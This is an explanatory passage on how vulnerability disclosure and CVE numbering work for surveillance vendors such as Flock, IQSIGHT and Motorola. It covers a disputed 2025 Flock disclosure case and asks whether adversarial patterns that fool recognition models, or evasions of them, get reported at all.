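Software companies faced a similar dispute decades ago and settled on a compromise. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, the company gets time to fix it, and then one of them publishes the details. Many flaws also receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw in the same way. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describes how approved organisations, called numbering authorities, assign the numbers and publish the records.

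Surveillance vendors have adopted much of this for ordinary software flaws. Flock accepts reports from outsiders and pays for some of them. *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the company became a numbering authority for its own products in October 2026. IQSIGHT, a maker of video security systems, had done the same in June (IQSIGHT, 2026). Motorola Solutions' *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Program Guidelines* offer researchers a place in a "Security Hall of Fame", though the company can change or end the programme at any time.

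A reporting programme doesn't guarantee that customers hear about flaws promptly. A researcher told Flock about several flaws in March 2025. *Trust Me, Bro*, a post on the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, says Flock told nobody, including its customers, until the researcher published a report in November. It adds that Iowa's Department of Public Safety, a Flock customer, confirmed it had received no notification. Castaldo, however, says that Flock issued a public security alert in May 2025, that the flaws were of low severity, and that Flock's staff already knew about them.

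The larger gap is in what people report, since neither of Castaldo's posts mentions patterns that fool the recognition model. It is unclear whether such a pattern would qualify for a CVE number. Flock would normally decide first for its own cameras, though a researcher can dispute its decision within the CVE programme. A model's weakness is also harder to fix than a faulty line of code, because a new pattern may defeat even a retrained model.

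Operators also don't have to report evasions publicly. The AI Act will require developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A wrongful arrest after a false match might count, but a failure to recognise a wanted person on camera probably wouldn't, even if the police found out later.
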